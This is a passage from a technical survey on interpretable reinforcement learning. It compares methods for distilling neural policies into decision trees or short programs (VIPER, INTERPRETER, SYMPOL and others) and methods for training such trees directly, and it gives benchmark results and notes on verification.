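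DAgger's guarantee depends on how much return a single wrong action can lose, assuming the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If this loss is at most *u*, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most about *uT*ε, plus a small term that does not grow with the task length *T* (ignoring logarithmic factors). Here ε is the error rate of the best available student on the collected states. With the same 100 steps and 0.1% error rate, the bound is about 0.1 if a mistake loses one unit of return. But if one wrong action can end the episode and lose all later return, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to 10.

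The guarantee is also not known to hold when the student is a decision tree, because it requires a learning method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed student, and no such method is known for trees. Researchers still use DAgger with trees because it works well in practice.

### VIPER: weighting the costly states

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER. Many teachers estimate how much return each action will bring, and VIPER uses these estimates to find the states where a mistake is expensive. Let *V*(*s*) be the return the teacher collects from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the return if the system takes action *a* in that state and the teacher controls it afterwards. The weight of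 a state is:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action *a*

VIPER follows the same rounds as DAgger, but before fitting each tree, it draws a new sample from the records, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. An ordinary tree-growing program then fits the tree to this sample.

For example, suppose a teacher controller drives a delivery robot down a corridor. It brakes in only two states, on a wet patch just inside the door and at the top of a staircase at the far end. The student is a decision tree with a single test on the robot's position.

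| State | Records | Teacher's action | Return with that action | Return after the worst action | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch | 20 | Brake | 20 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Dry floor | 75 | Drive on | 20 | 19 | 1 | 75 |
| Staircase | 5 | Brake | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

One test divides the corridor into two stretches, so the tree can brake on the wet patch or at the staircase, but not both unless it also brakes on the dry floor. If every record counts equally, separating the wet patch leaves 5 errors and separating the staircase leaves 20, so the program separates the wet patch. With VIPER's weights, separating the wet patch leaves errors with a total weight of 50, compared with 20 for the staircase, so the program separates the staircase instead.

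The unweighted tree agrees with the teacher on 95% of the records but drives down the stairs, while the weighted tree agrees on only 80% and its only error is a slight skid. Fidelity to the teacher is therefore a poor guide to how well a distilled replacement will perform.

Bastani and colleagues prove an exact version of this point. The return the student loses equals, on average, the sum over the states it visits in an episode of the teacher's value minus the value of the student's chosen action. They also construct a task in which a policy that agrees with the teacher in every state but one gets no reward, while a policy that disagrees almost everywhere gets nearly the maximum.

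VIPER's weighting removes the factor *u* from DAgger's bound, leaving *T*ε, but ε is now a weighted error that can be large. The bound improves only if the student is accurate in the critical states, which the weights encourage.

Bastani and colleagues measured how large a tree each method needed to reach a given return on the Atari game Pong. A tree's nodes are its tests and its leaves, the end points that hold the actions.

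| Return on Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) did not find this advantage in a later study, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran both methods on the original Atari version of Pong, and trees of equal size performed about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons, including that they used a different kind of test and limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. Their teachers' estimates of *Q* may also have been worse, and poor estimates would misplace the weights.

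### What a computer could prove about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that a computer could check them. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box in the space of possible inputs, defined by simple inequalities such as "the ball is left of 12". If the physics of the task is also simple, a program called a solver can combine the tree and the physics into one large set of inequalities and search for a case in which the controller fails. If the solver shows that no such case exists, the controller is safe in every state the inequalities cover, including those that no test run reached.

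Bastani and colleagues tried this on a toy version of Pong, in which one paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall. A distilled tree with 31 nodes got the maximum score in its test games, but the solver found a flaw: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The neural teacher did not fail in this case, although it may have had other flaws that nobody could look for in the same way. After examining the failure, they found that they could fix it either by adding one test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved that the controller never loses with either repair, and every check took under five seconds.

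This is the paper's best argument for replacing a network with a tree. Distillation introduced an error that did not show up in the perfect scores, but the tree was simple enough for a solver to find the error and for people to fix it.

The other proofs are narrower. In cart-pole, a cart must move to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. A three-node tree, with one test and two actions, earned the maximum return. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. Bastani and colleagues also wanted a controller that brings the pole back to rest at its target, but neither the network nor the tree distilled from it did this. Imitating a teacher will not normally give a student a safety property that the teacher lacks, so the researchers had to distil another tree from a different teacher, a classical control method designed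 for stability.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree never loses a point. Instead they computed how far the inputs could shift from a given state before the tree's action might change. This took under three seconds for the 769-node tree on each of five states. For a separate neural network that they had trained on the same inputs, a verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The software and the networks date from 2018, so the gap may be smaller today.

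### Why these trees are hard for people to read

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests and 385 leaves. If it is reasonably balanced, one decision takes about nine tests, but a reader who wants to rule out a dangerous action would have to go through all 385 leaves and work out where the ball goes next from each. The solver does this quickly and without missing any cases. The same robustness check on DAgger's 7,967-node tree, which is about ten times as large, took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

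Size is an even bigger problem for robots with many joints. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189, but it is too large to be readable. Kohler and colleagues object more generally that VIPER's deep trees fail Lipton's criterion of simulatability.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, limited the depth of their trees, allowing at most six tests on any path and therefore at most 64 leaves per tree. They worked on tasks with several agents, such as two defenders who must cover two targets before an intruder reaches the right one. Distilling each defender separately tends to miss the coordination between them, especially when the trees are small. Their algorithm therefore grows all the trees together, one level at a time. When it adds a test to one defender's tree, it predicts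 what the others' finished trees will do and drops training examples in which too few of them would act correctly. Because readable trees have few tests, it helps to use them on situations where the whole team can succeed.

### Short programs that drive a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a network that drives a simulated racing car into short programs rather than a tree. Their search starts from a human-written template, called a sketch, which allows if-then branches that each lead to a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for correcting the gap between a measurement and its target. It adds three terms, which depend on the current gap, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the measurement is changing. The search fills in the numbers and conditions so that the program's outputs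 stay close to the network's.

For one track, the search produced this rule for the accelerator, with engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1:

- the target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise
- acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the recent gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

The car has 29 sensors, but the rule uses only two. An engineer who knows PID controllers can see at once that the car speeds up when the engine runs below its target speed, eases off when engine speed is already rising, and targets a slightly lower engine speed when it is away from the centre line.

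The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds to lap the easier track against the network's 54.3, and 2 minutes 39 seconds to lap the harder one against 1 minute 50. But they steered more smoothly, with about a quarter of the network's variation in steering. Verma and colleagues also tested both controllers on four tracks neither had trained on. The programs finished all four, while the network crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also got much further when sensors failed. With the engine-speed and track-position sensors each liable to cut out half the time, the network covered 21 metres of the easier track before crashing, while the program covered nearly two kilometres.

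Some of this robustness may come from driving more slowly, which leaves more time to correct mistakes on an unfamiliar bend. Much of it probably comes from the sketch's PID structure, which engineers have used for decades and know to work reliably under many conditions. Without the sketch, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish a lap. The result therefore shows that human knowledge of the task can make a simple controller robust, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity alone does so.

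Two more variants tested the ideas behind DAgger. When the search used only the states the network had visited, it again found no program that could finish a lap. When it had no network to imitate and used only the reward, it found a program that lapped the easier track in 2 minutes 7 seconds, but nothing usable on the harder one. Imitating a good network can make a readable controller much easier to find, even though the network is unreadable.

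Verma and colleagues also used standard software tools to prove some properties of their programs. One proof shows that when engine speed has been nearly steady over the last six readings, the acceleration command cannot change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. Another shows that the command stays between about −55 and 53, but this bound is useless in this simulator, which cuts off extreme commands anyway. The paper assumes the programs are readable because of their form and does not test this on readers.

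### Programs short enough to edit

INTERPRETER, the method in the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, is designed to produce decision trees that people can read and change. It limits the trees to between 16 and 64 nodes and prints them as ordinary Python programs. To make up for the small size, it allows tests that compare two inputs, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle. A tree restricted to one input per test would need many tests to express the same comparison. On the Atari games, no tree without these two-input tests came close to the teacher's performance.

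Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games; Tennis was one of the two exceptions. On simulated robots, they matched the teacher for half-cheetah and a swimming robot but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance on legs.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for collecting divers. The network therefore never learned to bring divers to the surface, and neither did the program that copied it. Kohler and colleagues edited the program, adding one line at the top that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

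In Pong, the fault was less obvious. One of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. Because the opponent follows the ball, the two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, and the mistake did not affect the score. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, policies that rely on the paddle tend to fail. Kohler and colleagues replaced "enemy" with "ball" in that one test. The program then played as well as before in the normal game and no longer collapsed in the modified one. A supervisor with only the network would have had to suspect the problem and then design an experiment to reveal it.

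A third example suggests more caution. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. In the conditions it was trained on, INTERPRETER's program took the same action as the expert every time. But it chooses each action using five tests that subtract quantities such as plant biomass, grain weight and days since planting from a nitrogen figure. One could read the program for some time without guessing that the expert follows a calendar with three dates. The program therefore has full fidelity to the expert's actions but little faithfulness as an explanation of how the expert decides.

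Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by four methods, and INTERPRETER scored highest on explainability, interpretability and trust. The ratings are opinions from people who read code professionally, and the study did not check whether the raters could predict what a policy would do.

### Pruning a tree after distillation

Another way to get a small tree is to distil a large one and prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), which is still under revision, starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compares three pruning methods. One limits the tree's depth, and another stops splitting a branch once nearly all of its training examples have the same action.

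The third method counts how often the running controller passes through each node, removes the least visited nodes, and runs the controller again to measure its return. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. The second run is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are vital. In the corridor example, the robot reaches the staircase in only 5% of the records, so a method that only counted visits would first remove the nodes that handle the staircase. The third method did best on most tasks.

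The starting trees already show where distillation is cheap and where it is expensive:

| Task | Neural teacher's return | Distilled tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree performs about as well as the network on simple tasks. It does considerably better on the lunar lander, perhaps because the network had learned quirks of its training that the tree was too coarse to copy. On the two running robots, the tree gets about half the network's return. The half-cheetah result conflicts with the INTERPRETER paper, which reports that far smaller trees match the network. Ringer and Tokic say they used the same distillation method, but they describe fitting the tree to examples the teacher generated, which sounds closer to plain copying than to DAgger.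 That might explain part of the difference between the two results.

Pruning cut a tree for the continuous version of the lunar lander from 1,024 leaves to about 30. The return fell from 237 to 138 at 116 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves, which is 78% of the teacher's. A return of 200 is the usual threshold for solving this task, but the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, and returns varied between episodes by around 100 points in either direction. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so the 32-leaf tree should be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on it.

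Ringer and Tokic argue that the record of accepted cuts is itself useful, because an auditor can see what each cut removed and how much it reduced performance. Like most work in this area, their study uses the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and doesn't test it with human readers.

### Forty thousand policies

The largest experiment of this kind is the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues that produced the nine-number mountain-car policy. They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into 15 classes of student:

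- linear policies
- ordinary decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees, which can compare inputs with each other, in the same five sizes
- small neural networks in four sizes, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16

They repeated this on 16 tasks, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighted version of DAgger wherever the teacher allowed it, and produced about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 of these were for eight classic control problems such as the mountain car, 5,000 were for four simulated robots, and only 400 were for four Atari games. There is therefore far more evidence for the conclusions about simple tasks than for those about games.

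Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both the classic problems and the robots, as the theory predicts. The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic problems, but on the robots and Atari games the average student did worse than its teacher even with the best imitation method.

Kohler and colleagues had 40,000 policies, far too many for people to compare for readability, so they used two measurements to stand in for Lipton's two senses of simulatability. The time a computer takes to calculate one action represents the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

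The software used to run a policy can distort such measurements. In the INTERPRETER study, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library. The 2025 study therefore "unfolds" every policy before measuring it, writing it out as a plain Python sequence of simple operations, without loops or fast matrix routines. Without this step, policies of the same class got nearly identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

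For each task, they then ran the best policy of each class for 100 new episodes, which guards against the lucky-winner problem in the pruning study. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, whose state consists of 20 numbers, and half-cheetah, whose state has 17. None solved Seaquest, whose state has 180.

Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as "solved" when a controller's return reaches 3,000. Ringer and Tokic's teacher for the same robot, trained with the same learning algorithm, earned 8,898. A student can therefore solve half-cheetah by this standard with about a third of a good network's return, even though it runs much more slowly than the teacher.

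The failure on Seaquest is also less conclusive than it looks. The INTERPRETER paper reports that small tree programs played the game at least about as well as their teacher, after the authors removed inputs that never change and cut the state from 172 numbers to 54. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different teachers and standards of success. But they suggest that an engineer who prepares the inputs well may find a simple policy where an automatic procedure does not.

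The best class of student depended on the task. On the lunar lander, a small neural network offered the best combination of return and simplicity by either measurement, and on Pong a tree did. Simpler policies did not always earn lower returns. On the lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return, and on Pong only the simpler policies solved the game. Restricting a student's form can prevent it from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, which may have happened here.

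Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict from a task's properties how simple its good policies would be. The number of inputs mattered most by far, with about 81% of the predictive weight for calculation time and 36% for program size. This is partly because a plain linear policy uses every input, whereas a tree can ignore most of them. A linear policy for half-cheetah combines 17 inputs for each of 6 motors, so it needs 102 multiplications per action. One for Seaquest combines 180 inputs for each of 18 possible actions, so it needs 3,240. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need 17 minutes to calculate one half-cheetah action and nine hours to calculate one Seaquest action.

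Finally, they measured how long a solver takes to check a policy. For each task they generated 500 random questions of the form "can the policy choose an action in this range when the state is in that range?" A useful example is whether a lander close to the ground can ever fire its engine downwards. Checking time rose steeply with the policy's size and calculation time. They tested only small neural networks, not trees, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The experiment confirms that a smaller network is easier to verify than a larger one, as Barceló and colleagues' theory suggests.

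### Do running time and program size measure understanding?

Kohler and colleagues check their two measurements, calculation time and program size, against user studies that favoured decision trees over equations. Calculation time gives the same ranking, with trees ahead of networks. Program size sometimes gives the opposite ranking, since a small network can be a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. They count this as support too, because it fits Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. Since either ranking would match an existing belief, almost any result would have seemed to confirm the measurements.

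The measurements are useful for ruling out policies that are too complex for a person to follow. Nobody will work through a thousand operations by hand to get one action, or read a program that runs to hundreds of pages.

Running time and program size are less useful for choosing between two short policies. A processor multiplies −30.830 by 0.01 about as fast as it checks whether a number is below zero, but most people need a pencil for the multiplication and can check the sign at a glance. A program's size in bytes depends on how many decimal places its numbers are printed to. Neither measurement accounts for whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. Replacing "ball height" with "input 13" throughout a program would make it shorter and no slower, so its score would improve.

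Running time and program size don't measure how easily a person can find an error, as the Pong program shows. Before the edit, it steered partly by the opponent's paddle, and afterwards it steered by the ball. Changing that one name left its running time and size almost the same. Yet the program's readability mattered in that case because a person could notice the wrong name and know what to change. Whether people actually notice such errors depends on their knowledge of the game, the names in the program and how carefully they look.

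## Simulation experiments: training the simple controller directly

A distilled tree copies its strategy from a neural network. The network has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers and can follow a strategy full of special cases, but a tree with eight leaves is too small to represent them. The small tree that copies the network most closely may therefore earn less reward than one that follows a simpler strategy, which the network's training did not favor. Several research groups have tried to find these simpler strategies by training the tree directly on the reward.

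### A road with potholes

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which the best large controller and the best small one behave differently. A vehicle travels 50 units along a three-lane road, and the controller's only input is the vehicle's position. Each action selects a lane for the next half to one unit. The vehicle earns one point per unit in lanes 2 and 3 but loses five points for each pothole it hits there. In lane 1, which has no potholes, it earns 0.9 points per unit.

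The potholes lie one to two units apart, each in lane 2 or lane 3 at random, so there are about 33 of them. Three strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy | Tests the tree needs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Weave between lanes 2 and 3 | About 16 | 50 |
| Stay in lane 1 | None | 45 |
| Stay in lane 2 | None | About −35 |

A good network learns to weave because weaving earns the highest return. If an engineer distils this network into a tree with a single test, nearly all the training examples are labelled "lane 2" or "lane 3", in roughly equal numbers, so each of the tree's two leaves chooses one of those lanes. The vehicle then hits nearly half the potholes and finishes with a negative return. A tree that always chose lane 1 would earn a return of 45, even though it would almost never agree with the network.

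DAgger and VIPER can't fix this. They change which states the tree is fitted to and how much weight each state gets, but the network still outputs lane 2 or lane 3 in those states.

Topin and colleagues' own method, CUSTARD, makes building the tree part of the task. Before each move, the controller receives only a range for the position, initially 0 to 50. It can either choose a lane or, for a small penalty, narrow the range by testing, for example, whether the position is above 25. A neural network learns when to test and when to choose a lane. Because the network acts only on the range, its behaviour is equivalent to a tree. A program can extract that tree by running the network on the full range, then on the two ranges that its first test could produce, and so on until every branch ends in a lane. The tree reproduces the network's choices exactly, so the engineer can discard the network.

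When Topin and colleagues limited tree depth, CUSTARD used lane 1 wherever the tree was too shallow to dodge potholes, while VIPER kept imitating the weaving and earned less. They also ran both methods 50 times without a depth limit. One version of CUSTARD produced trees about one test deep and earned 45.4 on average, while VIPER earned 46.3 with trees six tests deep. Another version of CUSTARD earned 49.2, but its trees were nearly ten tests deep. In a second task, making items in the right order, the two methods earned about the same return with trees about four and six tests deep.

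### The best possible tree of a given size

The pothole road was built to make imitation fail, so it doesn't show how often imitation fails in other tasks. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) looked for such failures in 13 small tasks by searching for the best possible tree in each. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete model of the task, consisting of a finite list of states and, for every state and action, the reward and the probability of each next state.

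Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, with each later step counting slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ of 0.99. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the expected reward for that action. OMDT maximises the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, under the condition that departures from every state balance arrivals:

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = *p*₀(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s* | *s*′, *a*) *x*(*s*′, *a*)

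The left side counts departures from *s*. On the right, *p*₀(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and the sum counts the discounted arrivals from every other state *s*′ and action *a*. To make the controller a tree, OMDT also requires *x*(*s*, *a*) to be zero unless the tree's path for *s* ends in a leaf with action *a*. A standard solver chooses the tests, the leaf actions and the visit counts together. As it searches, it computes an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. Once the best tree found so far reaches this limit, that tree is provably optimal.

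Vos and Verwer allowed three tests on any path, which gives at most seven tests and eight leaves, and two hours of computing. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher, so a poor result couldn't be the teacher's fault. On their scale, a random controller scores 0 and the best controller of any size scores 1. Five of the 13 tasks show the range of results:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
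| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 squares | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over all 13, OMDT did better on eight, tied on three and did worse on two. The clearest example of imitation wasting leaves is the frozen lake, where an agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The perfect teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But an agent following VIPER's tree almost never got that far, and the tree had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves for the squares its agent reached.

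The XOR result has a different cause. In that task the right action depends on two coordinates together, and testing either one alone gives no information about it. VIPER builds its trees one test at a time, choosing the test with the largest immediate benefit, so it has no good basis for choosing the first one. A better tree-building algorithm might close much of this gap while still imitating the teacher.

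In eight of the 13 tasks, the seven-test trees performed nearly as well as the best controller of any size. For a robot crossing a three-dimensional grid, OMDT matched the optimal return with seven tests, while a program that exactly copied the optimal controller needed 68. Like the theorem about mazes, this shows that a simple and nearly optimal controller exists for some tasks. But these tasks have a few hundred states and known probabilities. In tic-tac-toe, OMDT's tree after two hours of searching was much worse than the one VIPER found in about 20 seconds. The solver proved its tree optimal in only seven of the 13 tasks.

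In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) try to extend exact search to larger tasks. They call the difference between the best readable policy and the best unrestricted one the "imitation gap". Their method alternates between computing how much each state is worth under the current tree and searching for the best tree given those values, which splits one large problem into smaller ones. They ran it on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, again with three tests per path and with an hour of computing. Starting from scratch, SPOT did slightly better than OMDT on five tasks and worse on four. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it scored 0.64 on one network-protocol task, where OMDT scored 0.05 after an hour. On the tiger task it scored 0.65, compared with 0.81 for OMDT after an hour. They compared SPOT only with OMDT, so the results don't show how it would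 do against imitation on these larger tasks.

Their tiger tree also shows how easily people read too much into a short rule. Xiong and colleagues write that in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below the antelope and down when it is above it. But the test they give compares the tiger's height with a fixed value of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and does not use the antelope's height. If the tiger is at 0.25 and the antelope is at 0, the rule sends the tiger up, away from the antelope. The tree has only eight leaves, and its designers were explaining it as an example of readability, but they still described a more sensible strategy than the one in the tree.

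### Why gradients do not work on trees

Most control tasks come without a complete list of states and probabilities, and a continuous task such as the mountain car has infinitely many states. Engineers usually train networks for these tasks by policy gradient. They run the controller, find which actions led to a higher return than expected, and adjust every number in the network slightly to make those actions more likely. Working out which way to adjust a number requires a slope, meaning how much the output changes when the number changes a little.

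A tree has no useful slopes. If it tests whether velocity is above 0.015 and the car is moving at 0.01, lowering the threshold to 0.012 has no effect on the action, so the slope is zero. The action flips all at once when the threshold passes 0.01. The choice of which input to test has no slope either, because there is nothing halfway between testing position and testing velocity. A change near the top of the tree also sends many states down different branches, where the leaves may have been tuned for other situations.

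One remedy is a soft tree, in which every test gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The state goes down all branches at once, and the tree averages the leaves. Soft trees have slopes, but they are hard to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows one for cart-pole whose top test adds up all four inputs with different weights and converts the sum to a probability. The top test in an ordinary tree for the same task checks whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. Designers can round a soft tree to an ordinary one after training, but its performance may drop sharply. In the same paper, rounding reduced the return on cart-pole from 500 to 128.

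### Hard tests forward, soft slopes backward

SYMPOL, the method Marton and colleagues propose, trains an ordinary tree from start to finish. It uses two different versions of each test, one for acting and one for learning. If *v* is the velocity and τ the threshold, the test is:

round( 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*v* − τ)) )

The expression inside the brackets is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *v* = τ. Rounding turns it into 1 if the velocity is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. SYMPOL uses the rounded value when the car drives, so the controller is an ordinary tree throughout training. To update the tree, the algorithm skips the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function, which engineers call a straight-through gradient.

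With the car at 0.01 and the threshold at 0.015, the smooth function gives about 0.499, which rounds to 0, and the car pushes left. If pushing left leads to a poor return, the algorithm calculates from the smooth function that a lower threshold would raise the 0.499, so it lowers the threshold a little. After enough such updates, the threshold drops below 0.01 and the car pushes right. SYMPOL learns which input to test in the same way. Each test stores a score for every input and uses only the input with the highest score, but the updates adjust all the scores.

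The policy gradient also requires an estimate of the return expected from each state, which is used to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In SYMPOL, a separate neural network, the critic, makes this estimate. The critic can be as complex as its designers like, because it never chooses an action and they discard it after training. Direct training therefore still involves a neural network, though the controller itself contains none.

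A single update near the top can disrupt the whole tree, so SYMPOL also collects more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. The average return fell when Marton and colleagues switched off this or any of their other adjustments.

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that using one function to act and another to learn means the updates improve a function slightly different from the tree that acts, and that the errors may build up over a long training run. They tested this on an artificial problem in which a student tree had to recover only two missing numbers in its top test. Straight-through gradients settled on wrong values, while an alternative method that trains several leaves at once and gradually reduces them to one moved steadily towards the right ones. However, their student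 applied the straight-through step once, when choosing among its leaves, whereas SYMPOL applies it at every test, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Panda and colleagues avoid the approximation by writing the tree as an equivalent neural network, whose slopes are exact when the output is one of a fixed set of actions. They report that their trees match ordinary networks on tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs. But each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of the inputs, so with 32 inputs a reader would have to work through a 32-term formula at every step down the tree, which removes much of the readability. They did not compare their method with SYMPOL.

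### Direct training against distillation

Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL five times on each of ten tasks and ran each resulting controller for five episodes, giving 25 evaluations per method and task. For comparison, they trained neural networks with the same learning algorithm and distilled them into trees up to five or eight tests deep, using a version of DAgger. These are the average returns on the five control tasks:

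| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

Direct training clearly beat distillation on the lunar lander and the pendulum. On the pendulum, SYMPOL closed about four fifths of the gap between the deeper distilled tree and the network. On the lunar lander it closed only about a quarter, and its return of −57 is far below the 200 that counts as solving the task. None of the three trees would work as a lander controller. On the mountain car, the distilled trees did slightly better than SYMPOL.

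Trees can probably do better on the lander task than this result suggests. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees scored above 200 before pruning, and came close to 200 on the continuous version of the task with only about 32 leaves. SYMPOL's lander trees averaged 55 nodes, or about 28 leaves. The tasks and teachers were not identical, but the comparison suggests that how engineers distil and prune a tree can matter more than whether they use a teacher.

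Marton and colleagues emphasise a different number, the effect size of the drop in return from the trained model to the deployed controller. They subtract the deployed controller's average return from the trained model's and divide by the spread of the returns. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. Averaged over the five control tasks, it is −0.019 for SYMPOL, 3.449 for distilled trees of depth 5 and 2.527 for distilled trees of depth 8.

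SYMPOL's figure is close to zero almost by definition, because the same tree is used in training and in the final test. The remaining difference comes from using different sets of test episodes. On the mountain car, SYMPOL happened to score better in the final test than during validation, for an effect of −1.035, which offsets small losses elsewhere. Without the mountain car, the average would be about 0.24, which is still small. The effect size shows that nothing is lost in conversion, but a poor controller can have a small effect size too. On the lander, SYMPOL loses little between training and use because its return was already low in training.

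SYMPOL's trees were also smaller, averaging 50.5 nodes on the control tasks after a program removed tests that could never change the outcome. The distilled trees averaged 60.3 and 291.6. SYMPOL's mountain-car trees averaged 23 nodes, and the one Marton and colleagues print mainly follows the familiar one-line rule of pushing in the direction of motion. Its remaining tests mostly set how hard to push at each position, which saves fuel.

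Switching to A2C, an older and less stable learning algorithm, widened the difference. The networks still earned 208 on the lander and −202 on the pendulum, but the depth-8 trees distilled from them fell to −367 and −1,526. SYMPOL's trees earned −85 and −502.

### Grid worlds

The other five tasks take place on small grids, where an agent has to reach a goal square, sometimes past lava or through a locked door. The agent earns a return just below 1 for a successful episode, depending on how quickly it finishes.

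| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| Locked door | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Gap in lava, small grid | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Gap in lava, larger grid | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

Here SYMPOL matched the network or came very close on four tasks and did much better on the larger lava grid. The inputs probably explain why. On a grid, the controller needs to know things like whether lava is directly ahead, which a single test can determine. Landing a spacecraft depends on continuous combinations of height, speed and angle, which a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate in steps. A designer choosing between a tree and a network can therefore learn a good deal from the list of inputs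 before training anything.

### A different direct method, with mixed results

The SYMPOL figures come from its developers. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis on the same family of methods, reprints them and adds no independent test. The best check on the general claim is another team's method for training trees directly, which gave a less favourable result.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, a method that doesn't need gradients through the tree. DTPO runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and calculates how the action probabilities in each recorded state should change to raise the return. An ordinary tree-growing program then fits a new tree from scratch to the corrected probabilities, and DTPO keeps the new tree if it is an improvement. After up to 1,500 rounds, DTPO sets each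 leaf of the best tree to always choose its most probable action. Like SYMPOL, DTPO uses a neural critic only during training.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree, and neither method was better overall:

| Task | VIPER | Its teacher | DTPO | Network trained by policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 306 | 494 | 493 |
| Pendulum (two actions) | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
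| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
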